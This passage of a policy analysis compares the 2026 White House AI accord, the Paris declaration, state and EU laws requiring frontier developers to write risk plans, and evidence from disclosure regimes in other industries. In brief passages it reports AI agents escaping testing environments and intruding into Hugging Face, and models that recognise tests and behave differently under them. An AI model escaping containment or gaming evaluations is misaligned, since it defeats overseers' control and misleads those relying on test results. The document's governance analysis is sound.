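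President Trump met the companies on 29 September. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted the principles. Six people signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

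The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its text, which begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
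2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories' only comment on future law was that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps". The accord carries no penalties and originally had no dates.

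The company decides what "operating as intended" means for its own controls. A developer can choose an easy biological-weapons test and run it faithfully, and an auditor who keeps to the wording would have to report that the control works. The four layers also don't set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The accord is therefore self-regulation with some coordination. Its main addition is the outside auditor, and how independent such an auditor can be is a separate problem.

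Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump said he would appoint people to watch over the agreement. In early October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. He has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The four are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

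The Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that it has no budget and no statutory authority. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, from consumers to religious organisations. Ferguson, however, has powers of his own through his commission, which had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

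On 3 December, after a meeting between the force and the six companies, the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
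| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make some failures easier to identify. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by the end of the year will have broken its promise, whereas in September there was no deadline by which to judge such a promise. But the commitments remain voluntary, and they set no date by which an auditor must finish its work. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, some of them very low.

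### How people judged the accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways and sees in it a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

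The December timetable gives this view some support. The companies went from a page of principles to specific dates in nine weeks, far faster than Congress was likely to pass a law. If no one yet knows the best controls against a model that hacks its way out of a test, there is a case for letting six companies try different ones before lawmakers require any of them.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents and expected such failures to do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected self-policing altogether. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

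Pascal's objection is harder for defenders of the accord to answer. Jia worries that the companies may not mean well, and good auditors might relieve that worry. But even a well-meaning company in the prisoner's dilemma skips an expensive test, and the accord changes its payoffs only if breaking a promise harms the company.

The accord's backers differed on how much it had achieved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the work was finished. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start".

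### How credible was the threat?

The government made very little effort to threaten regulation. Rugaber and colleagues report that, earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A government following Segerson and Miceli's model would instead have named the law it would support if the companies refused, and set a date by which they had to agree.

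Congress did not seem much more likely to regulate. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier House AI task force's proposals had been "rendered obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". Bills existed, but in September 2026 a company had good reason to think a federal law unlikely.

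Six companies still signed the accord, perhaps because keeping its promises would cost them little. Suppose keeping them costs a company 5, because it already does much of what they require, and a federal law would cost it 100. Signing to avert the law is then worthwhile if the law's probability is above 0.05. Measures that cost 40, such as months of extra testing before each release, would require a probability above 0.4, so a threat just strong enough to secure the accord would not secure them.

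The companies also faced pressure from state laws and lawsuits. Several states were passing AI laws, and a voluntary national agreement could help the companies argue that such laws are unnecessary. OpenAI faced a class action over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A record of outside audits might help a company defend itself in court, whatever Congress does. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the accord, if any, to credit to the White House.

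FTC enforcement may be the most credible part of the threat, since the agency needs no new law to act. It has long brought cases against companies that break public promises to consumers, so a developer that announces an audit and never carries it out could face a legal claim. But if specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, companies will prefer to make vague ones.

The argument that the threat of regulation induces voluntary action also assumes that companies would rather not have a law, which may not be true of some. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better when everyone tests than when everyone skips testing. A law requiring every developer to test would therefore make it better off, so the threat of one gives it no reason to test alone. Amodei, who has called publicly for slower development, may see regulation this way. The threat works best on companies that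 expect to lose from a law, but these companies are also the most likely to spend money lobbying against it.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, which fits Dawson and Segerson's account of free riding, since both would benefit if it prevented legislation. They could also have had a more innocent reason. Their absence probably matters less than the weakness of the promises, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories.

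If developers are in the assurance game, even an accord with no enforcement could help by letting each see that the others are being careful. Trump seemed to have something like this in mind when he said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". But under the four layers, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, not to its competitors or the public. A rival may learn in January that OpenAI has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

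### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, six weeks after the White House accord, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that gives public authorities a larger role. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

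The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits its signatories to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to accept those authorities' oversight. In Washington, the companies had promised to meet their own standards. The Paris signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format, which would give rivals some of the information that the assurance game requires. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

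This is closer to a shadow of hierarchy, but a weak one. The declaration contains no penalties or deadlines, and a promise to follow official standards has little effect in a country that has none. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers, so the promise mostly repeats the law. The United States, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign.

Microsoft signed in Paris after declining in Washington, although the Paris text is stricter on paper. Companies evidently consider more than how strict the wording is when they decide whether to sign, and they are free to do so because neither document includes a penalty for breaking it.

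## Laws that require developers to write and follow risk plans

Legislators can bind companies that never signed anything and punish those that break their promises, which the White House accord and the Paris declaration could not do. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that require large frontier developers to write and follow their own plans for managing severe risks. This is management-based regulation with an element of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because government can punish a company for breaking its own rules.

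### What is in force

California's SB 53 came first among the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

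Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, but they don't need a plan until January 2028.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to meet these duties, and those that don't sign it must show that they comply in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

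As of early December 2026, the duty to write and follow risk plans applies in California and the EU but not yet in New York or Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. That standard may not last, because the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and has asked Congress to override them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

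### Who has to write a plan

All three states require a plan from companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The EU has no revenue test. It presumes that a model needs a plan at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.

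The tenfold difference between the two thresholds matters a lot. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between the thresholds. These are outside estimates, and Anthropic has published a framework for SB 53 even though none of the three models is its own. But if the estimates are roughly right, a developer could have one of the world's most capable models and no duty under any state law to write a risk plan. If developers learn to get more from the same computing power, even more capable models will fall below the higher threshold.

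The EU's threshold may instead prove too low. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

The revenue test creates another gap. A new company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had much revenue, and the state laws would not require it to write a plan. A test based on spending would cover such a company.

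### What the plan must contain

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, gives ten matters on which a developer must describe its approach:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards when a model reaches them;
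4. reviewing the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the plan;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry out the plan;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

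A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

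The law lists the topics a plan must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it chooses the test, the threshold and the safeguards. It must also describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it may choose to use them rarely. CSIS found that in July 2025 legislators added a requirement for developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the bill passed.

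The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) both repeat California's ten items, but the New York bill makes one change of wording that may matter. A Californian plan "describes how" the developer "approaches" each item, while a New York plan "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A company could describe an approach in a paragraph of principles, but it would presumably have to name procedures to describe in detail how it handles something.

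The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes well beyond any state's law. A company that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

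Above all, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The state laws have no such rule. Under SB 53, a developer could release a model after an alarming result if its own plan allowed it and it summarised the result in a public report.

### Approval, changes and legal force

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
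|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, under the AI Act |
| Must an official approve the plan? | No | No | No, but an outside auditor checks compliance every year | No, but the AI Office receives an unredacted copy |
| How often must the company review it? | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate |
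| What must the company do when it changes the plan? | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Same | Same | Record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| What makes it binding? | The attorney general can sue over a breach of the plan | Same | Same | The AI Act; the Code is one way to comply with it |

No government has adopted Braithwaite's approval step. These laws are closer to the American rules for meat processors' hazard plans. State officials can object if a plan omits one of the ten items, but they have much weaker grounds to object if it covers all ten badly.

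A developer can also weaken its plan. The state laws require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but they don't limit what it may change. They also don't make clear which version binds the company between the change and its publication. If Anthropic's old promise to pause had been part of a plan under SB 53, the company could still have withdrawn it in February 2026 by publishing a new version with an explanation, which is roughly what it did. The Code is stricter here because it requires a signatory's plan to remain "at least state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard its rivals had kept would struggle to meet that standard.

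The state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and a developer that fails to comply with it can be fined. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about whether the company is following its plan, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it abandons a commitment but keeps advertising it.

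### How much the laws took from companies' own frameworks

Legislators in California and New York openly modeled their laws on industry practice. Both statutes contain findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice" but that not all developers disclose enough. CSIS compared six state bills, the EU Code, a proposal by Anthropic and the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine include publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and taking measures to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures.

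*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does the same exercise in more detail for Europe. For each safety measure in the Code's third draft, it collects relevant passages from companies' public documents. CSIS describes the result as showing a great deal of alignment.

CSIS concludes that the more modest bills became law, and that these mirror what the industry already did. California's SB 1047, a stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement.

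For a company that already has a serious framework, the laws therefore mainly add legal risk if it ignores its plan and a duty to explain any material change. They demand more of a company that had no framework or didn't follow the one it had. Such companies matter most in the assurance game, because distrust of a single rival can be enough to stop the others from testing.

### When planning duties work better than direct rules

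Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain when a government should require plans, based on how easily officials can measure the results they care about and how much the regulated companies differ.

| | Companies are alike | Companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Set the result or prescribe the method | Set the result |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe the method | Require a plan |

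Laws that require companies to write and follow risk plans are for cases where no single method suits every company and nobody can easily tell from the outcome whether a company has done enough. Food safety is an example, because contamination enters at different points in different plants and inspectors can't test every piece of meat for bacteria. When officials can measure the result, as with pollution at a chimney, they can set a limit and let each factory decide how to meet it. If they can't measure the result but the factories are all alike, they can require one good method everywhere.

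Frontier AI clearly belongs in the bottom row, because nobody can measure how much a model has raised the chance of a biological attack, and a few years without one would prove little. The column is harder to choose. Frontier developers build broadly similar models, which would favour prescribing a method, such as one biological-weapons test for all of them.

The main argument for requiring plans in frontier AI is therefore that fixed requirements become outdated. If a 2023 statute had required developers to run quick tests of biological knowledge, they would still have to run them, although Anthropic's models now pass most of these tests. A planning duty lets a company replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature, but it also lets the company replace a good test with an easier one.

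Coglianese and Lazer recognise that planning duties are useful where officials can't measure results, but that this also makes the duties hard to enforce, because officials can't easily tell a good plan from a bad one. This matters less where a company's interests are close to the public's. A meat processor has its own reasons to plan well, because it will lose customers if it poisons them. A frontier developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, but it would bear the cost of delay itself, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

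### What happened when states required pollution plans

The best evidence on laws that require companies to write plans comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Around 1990, fourteen American states passed pollution-prevention laws that required factories to review their production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. The laws generally did not require factories to carry out their plans.

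Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested these laws with data on about 31,000 factories from the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal database that King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care. She compared changes in releases between states with and without planning laws. Factories subject to a law cut their releases by about 30% more than comparable factories elsewhere. She could detect this effect only for about six years after a state adopted its law.

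The effect is surprisingly large for laws that only made managers write something down. A likely explanation is that toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so managers who had to examine their use found ways to save. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a factory can make the easy savings only once. Factories in other states may also have caught up.

Factories report their own releases, so the estimate depends on their honesty. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes and also found strong evidence that such programmes affect pollution. But it points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

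These results look much better than those for Responsible Care, although Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, group that programme with planning laws. One difference is that a state law also covers factories whose managers would never have volunteered, and those factories may have had the most to discover.

If the savings explanation is right, planning laws for AI should work best on measures that cost little, such as the classifiers that several developers now use to screen for biological misuse. A company that had never assessed this risk might find a cheap way to reduce it. But a company will not discover through planning that a test lasting several months saves it money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer already knows what the test would cost and has decided against it. An effect that fades after six years is also less reassuring in AI, where the most important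 safeguards may not have been invented yet.

### How good the existing plans are

Just before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

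The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the most useful number here. A company can reasonably object that rules from nuclear power don't suit a young technology, but it's harder to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest in governance, even though appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

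Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some commitments had also become weaker in later versions without a clear justification, which the duty to explain changes could make less common.

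The scores measure only whether a document contains a commitment, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scoring involved judgment, and the benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for better risk management. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

Other graders have been almost as harsh. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. It also cites Project Midas's tracker of the Seoul commitments, which gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers C or worse. The graders had access to many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had inspected the companies separately.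 All three were grading voluntary promises, and nobody will know whether SB 53 has improved these until someone applies the same criteria to the plans companies have written since.

### Does punishing broken promises lead to weaker ones?

Critics of these laws worry that a company will promise less if it can be fined for breaking a promise. Consider two versions of one clause in a developer's plan:

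- **Precise:** "Before releasing a model, we will run a study that compares novices using the model with novices using only the internet. If the first group completes over 20% more of the tasks, we will not release the model until safeguards remove the difference."
- **Vague:** "Before releasing a model, we will assess biological risk by methods we consider appropriate, and may delay release if the results warrant it."

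If the study would take four months and a rival is about to launch, the developer might give the model a quick written test instead and release it. That would break the law under the precise clause but probably not under the vague one, even though the risk to the public is the same.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a large enough expected penalty led a developer to run tests. But a company that writes its own plan can choose the vague clause and skip the study without risking the penalty. A larger penalty only gives it a stronger reason to avoid the precise clause. The penalty also falls on the wrong company, since a developer that promised a lot and fell slightly short can be fined, while one that promised nothing can't.

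The frameworks already contained the vague phrases Stelling and colleagues found before any state could fine a company for breaking its plan, so fear of fines did not cause the vagueness. Some of it probably reflects uncertainty about which tests will still be useful in a year. But the laws give companies little reason to become more precise. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

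Existing laws partly address this problem, because a company can also break them by publishing a plan that doesn't meet the requirements. California's attorney general could argue that the vague clause fails to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds. New York's attorney general would have a better case, since the plan there must be detailed. The vague clause would clearly fail under the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers. How far the American laws prevent evasion will depend on whether an attorney general brings such a case and how a court interprets words like "approaches".

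Weak penalties may also give developers less reason to water down their plans. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. A developer that values its reputation for candour may not weaken its plan to avoid a fine that small, but the fine may be too small to make it follow the plan.

### Minimum standards for the plan

A more complete answer is to take away the company's freedom to write the vague clause. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's plan. For each of five kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, a plan would have to explain:

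- how the company tests for the risk, and why those tests are sufficient;
- the thresholds at which it must respond, in terms of a model's behaviour or test results;
- the point at which it will notify the federal government.

The plan would also have to include conditions for stopping development or release. Of the two clauses, only the precise one could meet these requirements.

ARI distinguishes between two checks that the state laws tend to treat as one. A compliance check determines whether the developer is following its plan, and an adequacy check determines whether the plan meets the minimum standards. A developer that follows its plan perfectly would pass the compliance check even if the plan is inadequate. Approved private examiners could eventually help check compliance, but only government could check adequacy.

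The regulator would update the standards regularly, drawing on companies' commitments, government testing and independent research. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. Once a company's safety commitment had become part of the standard, this rule would have stopped the company from withdrawing it just because its rivals had not made the same one.

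One difficulty with the proposal is that officials would have to know what a sufficient test looks like. They often don't, which is why planning duties are attractive. Officials could start with the peer ceiling, requiring every company to do what at least one has already promised. That would be a large improvement on the median plan and would need much less expertise than writing standards from scratch. It would not help with risks that no company yet handles well, such as loss of control, for which Stelling and colleagues found that most companies describe research directions instead of safeguards.

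The other difficulty is what economists call a ratchet effect. If the regulator may turn any safeguard that works into a permanent requirement, a developer has a reason not to demonstrate one. The strength of that reason depends on who else must comply. A developer that would gladly use an expensive safeguard if its rivals did too should welcome a rule requiring it of everyone, but one that hopes to get ahead by doing less will keep quiet about safeguards it knows are possible.

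With minimum standards like these, the law would no longer be purely management-based. The company would still write the plan, but government would decide how good it had to be. ARI accepts this and argues that developers should contribute to the standards but not write them.

### Do plans become paperwork?

A second worry is that companies will write excellent plans and change nothing else, as Responsible Care's members seem to have done on pollution. Bennear's results are evidence against this, since the plans she studied changed what factories did even though the factories weren't required to carry them out. But those factories had rarely looked for the savings before, whereas most leading AI developers already have safety teams that assess biological and cyber risks. These developers may learn little from having to write an assessment, though a developer that has spent almost nothing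 on safety could learn more.

The best sign that a risk plan affects a company's decisions would be a release that the company delayed or changed because of it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before release, and to summarise the results when it publishes a model. The EU Code goes further and requires the developer to send the AI Office a report before a model reaches the market, with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable. A company can write that justification after it has decided to launch, but officials will still have its argument on record if the model later causes harm.

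### Does the legal minimum become the maximum?

The third objection is that companies will do only what the law requires. Some developers may have adopted safeguards partly to prevent legislation, and that motive weakens once a law exists. Extra promises also become riskier, because anything a company puts in its legal plan can be used against it.

Companies can avoid that risk by keeping their voluntary commitments separate from the plan the law requires. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This answers part of the objection, because a company can keep making ambitious promises without fear of a fine for breaking them. But the law may then not enforce the most ambitious promises.

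Evidence from pollution control suggests that companies can be led to do more than the legal minimum. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that credible enforcement led many American pulp and paper mills to go further than the law required. Mills already within their limits cut their discharges further after regulators fined other mills. A mill can't control its discharges perfectly, so it aims well below the limit to avoid exceeding it by accident, and it leaves a larger margin when fines seem likely.

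This reply works much better for some AI laws than for others. A developer that promises its safeguards will block 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon has reason to aim for 98% if it fears a fine. If it promises only the safeguards it considers appropriate, it can hardly break that promise by accident, so it needs no margin. The mills' behaviour therefore supports measurable standards, such as those in the EU Code and ARI's blueprint, more than SB 53.

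A standard can also rise over time. Under the Code's requirement to remain state of the art, one company's better method can become the expected level for others. New York's regulator may add reporting and publication requirements, but the act doesn't expressly let it raise the standard of the plans. California's legislature would have to pass another law to raise its standard. If a future legislature is no more willing to act than Congress has been, the ten items that companies had largely accepted by 2025 could remain the legal minimum for a long time.

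## Public disclosure and incident reports

An outsider who reads a developer's risk plan can't tell whether the company follows it. California has no systematic way to check either, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Disclosure rules can supply better evidence by making companies publish facts about their models or report failures to an agency.

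### From a published fact to a safer model

Publishing a fact changes nothing by itself. Four things have to happen:

1. A company publishes facts that outsiders can compare with its promises or with other companies' results.
2. Someone reads and understands them.
3. That reader can reward or punish the company.
4. The company responds by becoming safer, and doesn't merely look safer.

Public disclosure could let customers reward developers for safer models, though every stage of this process can fail in practice. For example, if developers published how much their models help a novice with the steps of making a biological weapon, a bank choosing between two models could compare the figures and buy the safer one. The other developer would then have a reason to improve its safeguards.

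The summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers when they release a model must also cover how far outsiders were involved in assessing the risks. But each developer chooses its own tests, so two developers' summaries may have little in common. Developers may also not know the facts that matter. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contrasts frontier models with a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Statisticians could assess that program if its owner published the method. But some frontier models recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even complete test results might not show how they behave elsewhere.

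Few people have the time and expertise to read these documents closely, but some do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that its safety report had only clarified ambiguous wording in its framework. The group could do nothing about the possible breach except complain, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

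Customers can put pressure on an AI company by threatening to stop buying, but they have little reason to do so over catastrophic risks. A bank that gets a good model at a good price may lose nothing if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon, and the people at risk often aren't customers, so they can't make that threat. Prosecutors, legislators, investors, the company's own staff and its rivals are therefore more likely than customers to act on disclosures about catastrophic risks.

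### Drinking water, restaurants and heart surgery

Disclosure can reduce violations even when customers can't switch suppliers. In the late 1990s, a federal law began requiring American water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) tracked 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and found that having to mail the report cut larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

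Few households can change their water supplier, so the pressure presumably came from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment. That is encouraging for AI, because most of the people at risk from it aren't customers. But the water reports measured every supplier against the same legal limits, and frontier AI has no such limits. Some of the improvement may also not have reflected cleaner water. *Sampling Out* (2009), by Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, found that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided violations by taking extra samples, so that a bad result counted for less.

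A well-known example of disclosure is Los Angeles County's 1998 rule requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California, and also compared cities within the county that adopted the rule at different times. Inspection scores improved and diners responded to the grades, with revenue rising 5.7% at restaurants with an A and falling 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell 20%.

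Later research undermines the last of these findings. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) shows that the state's largest salmonella outbreak hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, although they had not changed their grading. The evidence that grades changed where people ate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduced illness.

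Disclosure did harm in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published bypass patients' death rates for individual surgeons and hospitals. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the adjustment misses. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The study included all heart attack patients, even those who never had surgery, to show whom surgeons were turning away.

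After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than before, judged by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. Heart-attack patients overall became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass, but the extra operations went to the healthier ones. Sicker patients did worse and cost more to treat. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

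An AI developer could do something similar by choosing an easier test, testing a weaker version of a model or not running a study that might produce worrying results. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that laws requiring a company to report only what its risk assessments find give it a reason to assess less. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment as well as the report.

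### What developers publish now

Left to themselves, developers have recently become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models' data, computing, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

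Part of the drop may come from changes to the index's questions and to the set of companies included. The scores also cover many things besides safety, such as where training data comes from. And they predate SB 53, which took effect a few weeks later, so they can't be used to judge whether the law has helped.

### Who should learn what

Developers can disclose information without publishing it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different groups. Only government would learn about training methods and upcoming training runs. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, details of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A developer would receive its rivals' information only if it shared its own, which would prevent free riding.

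For the biological-weapons test, the public might learn that a model gave meaningful help and that the company added safeguards. Government would learn which steps the model helped with, and rival developers would learn which safeguards had failed.

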